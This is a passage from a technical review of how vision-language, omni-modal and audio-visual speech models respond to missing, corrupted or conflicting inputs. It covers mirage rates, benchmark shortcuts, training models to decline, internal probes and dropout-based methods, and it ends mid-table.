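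The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as evaluators often do, raised most of the rates to between 90 and 100%. Models acknowledged missing images more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through their APIs, but this difference disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

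The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues distinguish these mirages from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to a real input. In a mirage, the model responds as if a missing input were present, though its final answer can still be correct.

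The mirage rate may be somewhat too high, because the judge looked only for an admission that the image was missing or a sign of doubt. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) compared a similar judge with human annotators on blank and mismatched images. The annotators agreed with fewer than half of the judge's mirage labels. The error is probably smaller on Phantom-0, which has no images for a reply to describe correctly.

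Later models behave similarly. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions paired with the right image, a black image, or an image from another question in the same or a different field. The paper reports mirages as a share of all inputs, including the quarter with the right image, so its rate cannot exceed 75%. As a share of the invalid inputs alone, the rates were about 97% for GPT-5.4, 92% for Kimi K3 and 76% for Claude Opus 4.8. When the prompt told the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, they wrongly accepted 24%, 16% and 15% of the invalid inputs, respectively. These models could often recognise an unsuitable image, but they usually did not mention it unless the prompt asked them to check.

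### Invented disease

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that did not exist. They repeated the request 200 times for each of five types: chest X-rays, brain scans, heart tracings, tissue slides and photographs of moles. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease clearly more often. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

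The prompt may have encouraged these answers by stating that an image was attached and asking for a "final diagnosis". Yes-or-no questions produced the opposite bias. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether a chest X-ray showed a named finding, but replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B said "No" whenever they answered. With no image at all, Gemma declined every question, while MedGemma answered "Yes" to 8% of them and Qwen to about 30%.

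The two studies used different models, so the form of the question may not be the only reason for the difference. In practice, an invented melanoma could lead to unnecessary treatment, and an unfounded "No" could leave a real disease undetected.

### Benchmark scores without images

A model can also keep much of its benchmark score without the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on six benchmarks and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

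These percentages include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five answer options, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to 57%. For Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 32% without images and 68.8% with them, the share falls from 47% to 25%. Gemini 3 Pro's scores also contradict a claim by Asadi and colleagues that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them.

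Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Without access to the X-rays, it scored higher on held-out questions than all the frontier models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original language model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it had probably not seen the test questions.

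This result implies that ReXVQA's questions and answer options contain patterns that predict the right answer. The small model had 100,000 examples from which to learn these patterns, while the radiologists had no such preparation. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not proof that a model used the image. Fine-tuning a vision-language model on the same data could also teach it these shortcuts. The result doesn't show that the frontier models ignored the X-rays, or that the small model knows much radiology.

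Lotfinia and colleagues tested more directly whether models use X-rays. They kept the question but replaced the X-ray with another patient's, which either matched the original on whether the finding was present or differed from it. A model that reads X-rays correctly should change its answer only when they differ. Gemma-4-26B changed 22% of its initially correct answers when the X-rays matched and 54% when they differed. Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B showed a similar pattern. All three used the image, but they kept about half of their initially correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "Yes" to every question.

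For the three models that used the image, blacking out the region that radiologists had marked as showing the finding changed 18 to 34% of correct answers. Covering an equally large region elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position, changed 10 to 15%. The marked region mattered more, but most correct answers did not change when it was hidden. The models were also no more confident in correct answers that depended on that region than in those that did not.

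The mix of questions in a test can hide such failures. MedGemma-27B-text, a text-only model, almost always answered "Yes", so it got 92% right on a set in which every finding was present and outscored Gemma-4-26B. On questions that required the image, Gemma-4-26B was about 10 points ahead in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. On 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

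Clinical notes can also supply the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models do better on clinical image challenges when the case text is more informative. Doctors use such text too, so relying on it isn't a fault in itself, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well a model reads the image.

### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the images and telling a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues argue that this misses many such questions. They gave GPT-5.1 three benchmarks without images, using two prompts. The first did not mention the missing images. The second added that the image had been removed and told the model to make its best guess and write down its reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects and higher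 in five.

They infer that the model works in two modes, reasoning cautiously from the text when told to guess and also exploiting hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if an image were present.

Other explanations remain, because the second prompt changed several things at once. Asking for a reason may have replaced a quick association with a less accurate explicit argument. The model may also have declined to answer more often, which would lower its score. Or the benchmark questions may have been in its training data, and the usual prompt may have resembled the memorised text more closely. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which is consistent with this last explanation. Testing an instruction of similar length that did not mention guessing would help separate these possibilities.

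### Filtering benchmarks with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. All the models being compared first answer the questions without images, using the prompt that doesn't mention that the images are missing. B-Clean removes every question that at least one model answers correctly, and the models then answer the remaining questions with images. With three models, B-Clean removed 74 to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks.

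Many of these questions may have been removed because of lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be correct on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models and their own collection of questions. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% that independent guessing would flag.

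Scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing. B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so it favours those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the models that swapped places were only one or two points apart after filtering, on sets of 428 and 514 questions, so chance could explain the change. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering, not as an absolute measure.

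### Why training leaves room for mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way vision-language models are trained. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest average loss for a model that uses the image is the entropy H(A|Q,V), which measures the uncertainty left once the question and image are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A|Q). The difference is

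H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

This is the conditional mutual information, or how much information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question. If both answers are equally common, ignoring the image adds 0.69 to the average loss. If 90% of the answers are "Yes", it adds 0.33, and at 99% it adds only 0.06, so training does little to make the model use the image.

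This argument applies only where the question predicts the answer well. In the ten fields that Ahmed and colleagues studied, providing the image improved accuracy by 1 to 77 points. But even a model that has learned to use images well can produce mirages, because its training examples always come with a valid image and the loss therefore never penalises what it does without one.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills in, or imputes, the missing image. It would average its answers over the images v that are likely for the question q, according to its training data:

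p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here, p̂(v|q) is the estimated probability of each image. If one image is much more likely than the others, the model answers as if it had seen that one. This could explain the bias towards disease, because images often enter training data because they show something noteworthy.

The imputation is an assumption and does not follow from the loss. If the estimated probabilities match the true ones, the integral equals p(a|q), the best prediction from the question alone. A model could therefore give the same answers without imagining an image, so it is impossible to tell from its choice of answer whether it imagined one.

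There is better evidence that ordinary training doesn't teach models to decline to answer. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with valid images, its mirage rate on blank and mismatched images rose from 45% to 96%.

### Training models to decline

Their remedy, called TIDE, has two stages. In the first, the component that connects the image encoder to the language model learns to pick the correct image for each question from five candidates. The second pairs each of 3,000 questions in turn with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model learns to answer in the first case and decline in the other three.

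Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten models, repeating the training with different random seeds for three of them. For this test, GPT-5.5 judged each reply using a caption of the image the model had received. The rate of mirages on blank and mismatched images was 45 to 88% before training and 3 to 18% after. It also fell from 38% to 5% on MMStar, a benchmark that was not used in training.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, show where errors remained and what the method cost.

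| Image shown | Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A wrong image from the same field is the hardest case, because the model has to notice, for instance, that a chest X-ray is not the one the question is about. Qwen also declined between 3.5 and 25% of valid questions, depending on the random seed. In one run, InternVL3-8B's mirages fell to 3%, but the model declined 44% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 53 to 36%.

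Most of the benefit seems to come from the second stage. In a separate test on Qwen, that stage alone reduced mirages to 6%, about the same as both stages together, while the first stage alone increased them. The model also needed examples of every kind of invalid image. Training with valid and black images eliminated mirages on black images, but mirages still occurred on 92% of wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall mirage rate at 77%. The model therefore did not learn to check in general whether its evidence was adequate. It did decline to answer more often as valid images became blurrier, even though its training included no blurred images.

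An instruction to abstain reduced Qwen's mirage rate to 7%, but the model then declined 38% of valid questions. An external filter that checks whether the image matches the question did about as well as TIDE on mirages and false refusals. TIDE gave more correct answers on valid images (45% versus 38%) because its training can also improve answers, while a filter can only block them.

### Detecting mirages from internal activity

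Mirages could also occur when the image is present but the model ignores it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Since nobody can directly observe whether a model ignored an image, they compared its replies with and without the image. They labelled a reply given with the image as a mirage if the model replied similarly and gave the same answer without the image, and as grounded if the model said it could not answer without the image.

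Ben-Levi and colleagues tested whether the probes were only detecting differences in wording. They rephrased each question several times and trained the probes on pairs in which the same image and nearly the same question led to different labels. Probes on the main stream of activity between layers then classified 57 to 75% of replies correctly, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the replies classified 45 to 67% correctly. The probes did better in every comparison, though in one the difference was little more than one percentage point.

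A second type of probe used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, and was 71 to 97% accurate. The labels also came from comparing replies with and without the image, so the probe may largely have detected that the two replies were similar. It also requires running the model twice for each question.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it builds a false image internally and answers from that, much like the imputation Ahmed and colleagues describe. The main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions whose wording gave Ovis little help with the answer. This evidence is indirect, and they present the distinction as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by altering the supposed false image inside the model and checking whether the answer changes.

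Detecting an unsuitable image is a simpler task, because the experimenter knows which images are wrong. Miah and colleagues trained a probe to detect mismatched images from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal activity just before the model began its answer. Given a random pair of one matching and one mismatched image, the probe ranked them correctly 90% of the time. Their own method, which uses a separate model called CLIP to compare the question with parts of the image, was correct 82 to 83% of the time. Unlike the probe, it also works with closed models, whose internal activity is not accessible. However, it did no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from another in the ReXVQA questions.

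## Models that see, hear and read, with one channel damaged or removed

Omni-modal models take text, sound, and images or video as input. If one of these channels is damaged, a user can leave it in or remove it. Under the ideal rule, leaving it in never lowers expected accuracy, because an observer who knows how unreliable a channel is can reduce its weight to almost nothing. A model that does worse with a damaged channel than without it is therefore giving that channel too much weight, or the damage disrupts the model's processing in some other way.

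In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared damaged and missing channels using SCEval, a test of 273 multiple-choice questions about videos or images with sound. They tested six versions of Gemini and eight other models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. They damaged the text in four ways (such as dropping or shuffling words), the images in seven (such as noise, blur and occlusion) and the sound in three (muting, cutting and distortion), each at four strengths. At the highest strength, for example, 70% of the words or of the sound track disappeared.

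On undamaged inputs, the models answered 64 to 84% of the questions correctly. At full strength, visual noise, dropped words and shuffled words each lowered accuracy by about 11 points on average, and muting lowered it by 7. Reducing the image resolution lowered accuracy by less than one point.

### Damaged against missing channels

To remove a channel completely, Kang and colleagues used blank frames, silence, or only the question and its answer options without further text. Their measure for each channel is

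M = accuracy with the channel missing − accuracy with the channel corrupted

A positive value means that damaging a channel does more harm than removing it. The averages were −4.27 points for text, +1.93 for vision and +2.69 for sound, so damaged text was better than no text, but a damaged image or sound track was worse than none. The sign for each channel was the same in all 14 models.

The size of M depends on the kind of damage, and Kang and colleagues do not say which kind they used for these averages. As a check, the table uses their results for individual kinds of damage. It shows average accuracy over the 14 models, with one severe kind of damage per channel.

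| Channel | Missing | Damaged | Difference | Reported M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (70% of words dropped) | 57.5% | 62.6% | −5.1 | −4.27 |
| Vision (strongest noise) | 61.2% | 62.4% | −1.2 | +1.93 |
| Sound (70% muted) | 68.1% | 66.4% | +1.7 | +2.69 |

The text and sound results still hold, but the vision result is reversed. Nine of the 14 models scored lower with blank frames than with the strongest noise, and noise was the most harmful type of visual damage on average. The claim that a damaged image is worse than no image therefore needs more support.

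For sound, 12 of the 14 models did worse with a partly muted track than with silence. This may be because a track with gaps still seems usable, while complete silence obviously contains nothing to hear. Kang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Removing an undamaged channel can help some models notice false details about the remaining one and make others worse at it. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, asked models questions that included a false detail about a film clip, such as a blue shirt where the film shows a maroon one. The models could choose an option saying that the visual or the audio detail was wrong. Removing the sound helped three of eight open models notice false visual details, by 5 to 6 points. Removing the video helped Qwen3-Omni notice false details about sound, by 14 points. MiniCPM-o 2.6 got worse at noticing false visual details without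 the sound and false audio details without the video.

### Heavy noise with lightly damaged text

Kang and colleagues also damaged several channels at once. With the strongest visual noise, all 14 models scored lower when the text had lost 30% of its words than when it had lost 70%, by 0.5 to 3.6 points (2.0 on average). Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, for example, scored 63.0% with 30% of the words missing and 65.9% with 70% missing. When the image was clean, the model's accuracy fell as expected with more words missing, from 72.2% to 64.1%.

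Kang and colleagues tentatively suggest that models rely more on text when it is less damaged than the image, and use the image differently when the text is visibly broken. Lightly damaged text could then mislead models, because it reads almost normally but may lack an important word. They stress that their data do not establish the mechanism.

The pattern may also be partly due to chance. With 273 questions, a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Comparing answers to the same questions reduces this uncertainty. However, the 14 models are not independent tests, since they share the questions and many are versions of the same model. Some other differences are hard to attribute to the damage. For example, with 70% of the words missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.6% with clean images and 77.8% with very noisy ones, and noise is unlikely to have helped it.

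Another limitation is that annotators discarded damaged images and sounds they could no longer interpret. They discarded 36% of the items damaged at full strength, including 83% of the most heavily occluded images and 56% of the most heavily muted tracks, but only 2% of the noisiest images. The remaining items are probably easier, so the results for occlusion and muting understate the harm.

Some of the damage also made the questions harder for people, so Kang and colleagues compared models and people on items where the original answer was still defensible. In five severe conditions, the models lost 5.5 to 10.9 points more than the people. Among the four models that also reported their confidence, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence rose from 17% on clean inputs to 32% under the worst combined damage, so stated confidence was a poor warning of errors.

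### The order of reliance

Al Nazi and colleagues used their Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark, in which channels contradict each other, to measure which channel matters most. On average, ten models answered 90.0% of the questions correctly when the text, video and sound all matched. Replacing the text lowered this to 70.5%, replacing the video to 83.9%, and replacing the sound to 89.3%. When two channels were wrong, accuracy was 79.6% with only the text intact, 68.7% with only the video intact and 36.4% with only the sound intact.

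The models therefore relied most on text, then on video, and least on sound. SCEval reports the same order for missing channels, with average losses of about 16 points without text, 13 without images and 6 without sound. The models may rely more on text because it provides stronger evidence, as in the two-channel evidence model, rather than because they are biased toward it. People recognised the objects about equally well from each channel, but a written description may be much easier for the models to interpret. Al Nazi and colleagues also acknowledge that their written passages may contain cues beyond the object's identity.

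They also report that sound had a negative Shapley value in seven of the ten models and conclude that it was harmful. This conclusion is doubtful because the correct response changes between conditions. It is nearly always to decline when all three channels are wrong, but nearly always to answer when only the sound is intact. Gemini 2.0 declined often, so it scored 81.8% in the first condition and 10.2% in the second. This difference accounts for almost all of its Shapley value of −0.24 for sound. The low scores with only sound intact show that the models used it poorly, but not that adding sound generally made their answers worse.

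### Declining to answer

When two of the three channels were replaced, the models declined to answer in 5 to 44% of cases, although human annotators almost never judged this right. When all three were replaced, the annotators nearly always judged declining right, but the models did so in only 14 to 81% of cases. Asking Gemini 2.0 to reason step by step lowered its rate with all three replaced from 81 to 51%. For most models, such reasoning slightly improved the overall match with human judgement, partly because they declined less often when they had enough evidence.

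The answer options probably explain why one intact channel is enough when the other two show different things. The replacement objects were chosen at random, so the answers they supported were often not on the list, and models could use the list to tell which channel was intact. Al Nazi and colleagues also tested two versions of Qwen3-Omni without answer options, and accuracy fell from about 66% when all channels matched to about 6% when two were wrong. Without the options, a model has little basis for choosing among three conflicting channels, and the same is true when a user asks an open question.

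The models' confidence hardly reflected the conflict between channels. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% with matching channels to 70.5% with two replaced, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues found evidence that the models' internal activity reflects some of the conflict even when their answers don't. Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16% of the questions with false visual details and at most 7% of those with false details about sound. Yet in seven of the eight models, simple classifiers reading the internal activity told true from false visual details with 77 to 86% accuracy. A classifier given only the text of the question reached 73%, so much of this signal came from the wording. The internal signal was weaker still for sound, with accuracy of 65 to 79% compared with 71% from the text alone.

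### Answering questions about silent sound

In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) tested how models answer questions about a missing channel. They used 658 short videos in which the source of the sound is visible, such as a ringing church bell. One question asked what could be seen and another what could be heard. When they replaced the sound with silence, Qwen2.5-Omni still answered 46.6% of the sound questions correctly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 59.2%.

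The models must have inferred the sound from the picture. These answers resemble mirages, except that the models had a good clue from another channel. They also had to choose from a list of classes, which may have encouraged them to guess. When the video was black, three of the four models still used the sound to answer most questions about the picture correctly, while PandaGPT gave incoherent replies.

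Chen and colleagues then swapped the sound tracks, so a church bell might appear with the sound of a barking dog. Gemini's accuracy on questions about the picture hardly changed, but its accuracy on questions about the sound fell to between 1% and 4%. Gemini was probably answering from the picture in both tests. This usually gave the correct answer when the sound was replaced with silence, because the original sound matched the picture, but almost never when the track was swapped. A model that ignores a channel can therefore look robust in a test that removes that channel.

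Adding a false caption, such as "Vehicle" on a video without vehicles, lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni and PandaGPT more than swapping the sound did. This fits the order Al Nazi and colleagues found, in which text ranked ahead of both video and sound.

### Training on complete sets of conflicts

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, traced this reliance on the picture to training data in which the image and the sound nearly always agree. If a cello is both visible and audible, a model can correctly answer "Is there a cello sound?" from the image alone, so training does not penalize it for ignoring the sound.

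To measure the problem, they took two samples with different answers to the same question and made all four combinations of image and sound. For image u and sound v, the margin m_uv is the log-probability of the first sample's answer minus that of the second's. If o and x are the two samples, the effects of the sound and the image are

E_A = ½[(m_oo − m_ox) + (m_xo − m_xx)]

E_V = ½[(m_oo − m_xo) + (m_ox − m_xx)]

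The effect of the sound (E_A) or the image (E_V) is the average change in the margin when that channel is swapped and the other stays the same. The Shortcut Index is the image's share of the total, |E_V| / (|E_A| + |E_V|). For a question about sound, the index should be 0. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the effects were 1.64 for sound and 1.68 for the image, so the image mattered as much as the sound.

The model was trained on the same four combinations. The correct answer was always the one supported by the channel the question asked about, whether sound or image, regardless of the other channel. Each image in a sound question therefore appeared once with each answer, so the image predicted the correct answer no better than chance. Whether the image and sound matched didn't help predict it either. Because the training included both kinds of question, the model could not succeed by always preferring one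 channel and had to use the question's wording to choose.

Ma and Lin started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni and compared this method with three alternatives. The first used only one of the two conflicting combinations in each pair, the second taught the model to report a mismatch, and the third was modality dropout. The table shows the results on 510 new conflicts between image and sound, all with questions about the sound. Some replies contained no answer that the scoring program could read.

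| Training | Followed sound | Followed image | Unreadable | Shortcut Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 56.6% | 0.6% | 0.56 |
| All four combinations | 61.3% | 30.5% | 8.2% | 0.21 |
| One conflict per pair | 45.1% | 36.9% | 18.0% | 0.28 |
| Reporting mismatches | 33.6% | 29.9% | 36.5% | 0.42 |
| Modality dropout | 43.8% | 41.6% | 14.6% | 0.40 |

Dropout raised the share of answers that followed the sound by only one percentage point. It can teach a model to cope without a channel, but not which channel to follow when two disagree, because a blank channel doesn't contradict anything. Whenever both channels were present in training, they still agreed, so following the image gave the right answer. If the correct answer stayed the same when the sound was blank, training would even have rewarded the model for inferring the sound from the image.

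Dropout did lower the Shortcut Index from 0.56 to 0.40. Unreadable replies account for part of its poor result. Among readable replies, 51% followed the sound after dropout, compared with 43% before training and 67% after training on all four combinations.

Using only one of the two possible mismatches for each pair leaves a smaller loophole. Suppose the training data include a visible cello with a trumpet sound, but not the reverse. When the question is whether a cello can be heard, the answer is then "no" whenever the image shows a trumpet and whenever the image and sound don't match. The model can learn either pattern without listening. Adding the fourth combination, a visible trumpet with a cello sound, removes both patterns.

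The improvement extended beyond the musical clips used in training. On questions about everyday sounds, a fully fine-tuned version of the model followed the sound in 62.5% of conflicts between sound and image, up from 44.4%. On ordinary musical clips, its accuracy on sound questions rose from 64% to 72%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, did not remove the shortcut on its own under any of the six reward schemes that Ma and Lin tried. Three schemes that also scored the model's description of the input increased the image's influence. But the improvement lasted when they applied ordinary reinforcement learning after the repair.

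The repaired models still followed the image in about three of ten conflicts. The method also requires knowing which channel each question is about, and it always treats that channel as correct. Ma and Lin used clear recordings, so their results don't show whether a repaired model would detect a sound track too noisy to trust or report a silent one.

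## Speech recognisers that listen and read lips

Audio-visual speech recognisers transcribe speech from a sound track and a video of the speaker's lips. The video helps because background noise doesn't affect it. Sound is still the main evidence, since many words look alike on the lips. *Read My Lips* (Razlighi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "pat", "bat" and "mat", which all begin with the lips closing.

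The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if a system adds many words. For Mandarin, researchers count characters instead.

Video often drops out, for example when a speaker turns away or switches off the camera. In *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Chang, Braga and colleagues (2023) call a recogniser robust if it does at least as well as the same network trained on sound alone, however much video is missing, and if its errors don't increase as more video frames become available.

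Recognisers trained in the ordinary way often fail this test. Chang and colleagues added babble, the noise of many people talking, at the same loudness as the speech (0 dB). Their standard audio-visual system had an error rate of 25.0% with complete video. With no video, the rate rose to 35.5%, higher than the 33.5% of its sound-only counterpart. Removing every second frame raised the rate only to 25.9%, but removing the same number of frames in one block did more harm, because whole words then had no video.

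Adding video can make speech recognition less accurate even when no frames are missing. Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, tested five leading systems on new clips chosen to resemble LRS3, a standard test set of TED talks. Three of the five made more errors with video than with sound alone. Llama-AVSR's error rate, for instance, was 16.5% with video and 15.3% without. Auto-AVSR made fewer errors with video (14.0% against 16.4%), but some of its training data came from the same collection of videos as the new clips.

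### Dropout and the shift towards sound

The usual remedy for missing video is modality dropout, which blanks video frames at random during training. In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained five Mandarin recognisers with dropout rates from 0 to 0.7 and tested each with between 0 and 100% of the video missing. The recordings came from living rooms where a television was on and several groups were talking at once. Higher dropout rates reduced errors when most or all of the video was missing, but increased them when the video was complete or nearly complete.

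A separate comparison varied the share of training clips with blanked frames. The table shows character error rates.

| Training | 0% missing | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |
| Complete video | 21.14 | 23.77 | 25.57 | 25.87 | 26.65 |
| Frames blanked in every clip | 23.26 | 23.68 | 24.27 | 24.95 | 25.91 |
| Frames blanked in half the clips | 21.72 | 22.56 | 23.37 | 24.46 | 25.64 |
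| Blanked frames plus a teacher | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 24.02 | 25.45 |

Without dropout, the system did worse than the sound-only one when half the video was missing. Blanking frames in every training clip let the system lose more video before this happened, but made it 2.1 percentage points worse on complete video, which removed about half the benefit of having video.

Dai and colleagues attribute this drawback to a bias towards sound. As the dropout rate rose, the audio-visual systems' transcripts became more like those of the sound-only system, and so did their internal activity on the same clips. The researchers argue that a recogniser bases its decision on features found only in the sound, only in the video, or in both, and that dropout makes it rely more on the sound-only features and less on the rest. If so, dropout on the dominant channel should make a system more balanced. They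 cite earlier work on systems that judge sentiment from text, video and sound, where text dominates. Dropping text in training made those systems robust to missing text without harming their normal performance.

The similarity measurements support this account, but Dai and colleagues did not measure the three shares directly. Unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop in performance. The system trained with frames blanked in every clip never saw a complete video in training, and the drop shrank from 2.1 to 0.6 points when half the training clips were complete. In principle, performance need not drop at all, because a system could easily recognise blank frames and rely on sound alone just for those frames.

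The harm from dropout also depends on the data. Chang and colleagues trained on 100,000 hours of YouTube clips, and blanking the whole video at random lowered the error rate on complete video from 25.0 to 24.3%. Dai and colleagues report that the bias is milder on high-quality recordings, where dropout acts more like ordinary data augmentation.

### A teacher with complete video

To counter the bias, Dai and colleagues first train a teacher on complete video. A student with the same design starts from the teacher's weights and receives the same clips with frames blanked. Its loss has two parts:

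L = β · KL(teacher's features, student's features) + (1 − β) · L_recognition

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's internal features are from those the teacher computes with all the frames. The second part is the usual penalty for wrong transcripts. With β set to 0.1, the student has to approximate the missing features from the remaining frames and the sound, so it must still use the video branch.

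The student's error rate matched the teacher's on complete video (21.11% against 21.14%) and was lower at every level of missing video. The fairest comparison is with a system that had the same starting weights and dropout but no teacher. The student's error rate was lower than that system's by 0.4 points on complete video and by 0.4 to 0.9 points when frames were missing. These gains are modest, but they came without the usual trade-off between accuracy on complete video and robustness to missing frames.

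The student succeeded partly by using sound to fill in missing lip features. When Dai and colleagues stopped sound from entering the video branch, errors rose by 0.25 to 0.42 points. Features reconstructed from the sound can't correct errors in that sound, so this may help less in heavy noise.

With no video, the student still had a slightly higher error rate than the sound-only system (25.45% against 25.13%). For this case, Dai and colleagues added adapters, small sets of extra weights in the audio branch. When the video is absent, the system activates the adapters and bypasses the video branch. This lowered the error rate to 24.94%, only 0.19 points below the sound-only system's. The adapters also had extra training on altered versions of the sound, which accounts for some of the improvement.

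The complete system also made fewer errors in unfamiliar noise. With new babble at −5 dB, about three times as powerful as the speech, its error rate was 55.7%, compared with 63.8% for the system trained with frames blanked in every clip and 75.8% for the sound-only system. The first two systems had the same video, so the second was making less use of it.

Chang and colleagues proposed an alternative, a cascade that places an audio-visual network on top of a sound-only one and skips the upper network when there is no video. If the lower network is trained first and then frozen, the cascade can't do worse than sound alone. But this version had an error rate of 30.1% on complete video at 0 dB, compared with 25.0% for the ordinary system. Training both networks together reduced the error rate to 26.1%, and the cascade still passed the team's robustness tests. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt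 the cascade for their living-room recordings, its error rate without video was 28.2%, higher than the 25.1% of their sound-only system.

*M2S-AVSR* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that adjusts the influence of the video from moment to moment, based on how clear the lips look and how well they match the sound. In one example, the gate's value fell as something covered the speaker's mouth and rose when the mouth reappeared. On an earlier set of living-room recordings, the system's error rate was 21.95%, compared with 22.13% for the best single system by Dai and colleagues.

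The gate seems to improve the system's use of video in general more than it protects against losing video. On TED talks with babble noise at 0 dB, adding the gate lowered the error rate from 5.43 to 2.84% with intact video and from 8.42 to 6.01% with 30% of the video masked. Masking added about 3 points to the error rate with or without the gate.

### How the balance changes with noise

Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, measured the reliance of six recognisers on sound and lips. For each piece of a word that a system produced, they estimated the Shapley value φ of every sound and video feature, which is its average contribution to the log-probability of that piece. The share of sound is then

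A = Σ_sound |φ| / Σ_all |φ|

In clean speech from LRS3, sound accounted for 63 to 73% of the total in most systems. With babble ten times as powerful as the speech (−10 dB), sound's share fell to between 39 and 46%. Auto-AVSR was an exception, as its share for sound stayed at about 57% at every noise level. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute this to the system's fusion step, which applies the same learned weights whatever the quality of the input.

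The balance also changed within an utterance. In clean speech, the share of sound rose from 65% at the start to 71% at the end in Whisper-Flamingo, and from 63% to 72% in Omni-AVSR. At −10 dB, it fell towards the middle of the utterance and then rose again in both systems. Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest that the words already transcribed help a system interpret the noisy sound that follows, but they did not test this, and the pattern comes from only the 20 longest utterances. In AV-HuBERT, the share varied by less than 3 percentage points.

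Cappellazzo and colleagues conclude that the systems have a persistent bias towards sound, because they expected the lips to dominate far more at −10 dB. The shares alone don't prove this. They use absolute values, so they count any influence on the output, helpful or not, and even very noisy sound may contain useful information. A more direct test is to check whether a recogniser does better without the noisy sound.

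### When noisy sound is worse than none

Razlighi and colleagues used short clips of people talking to compare word error rates from lip reading alone with those from lip reading and noisy sound together.

| Recogniser | Lips alone | With babble at −5 dB | With babble at −10 dB | With another speaker at −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
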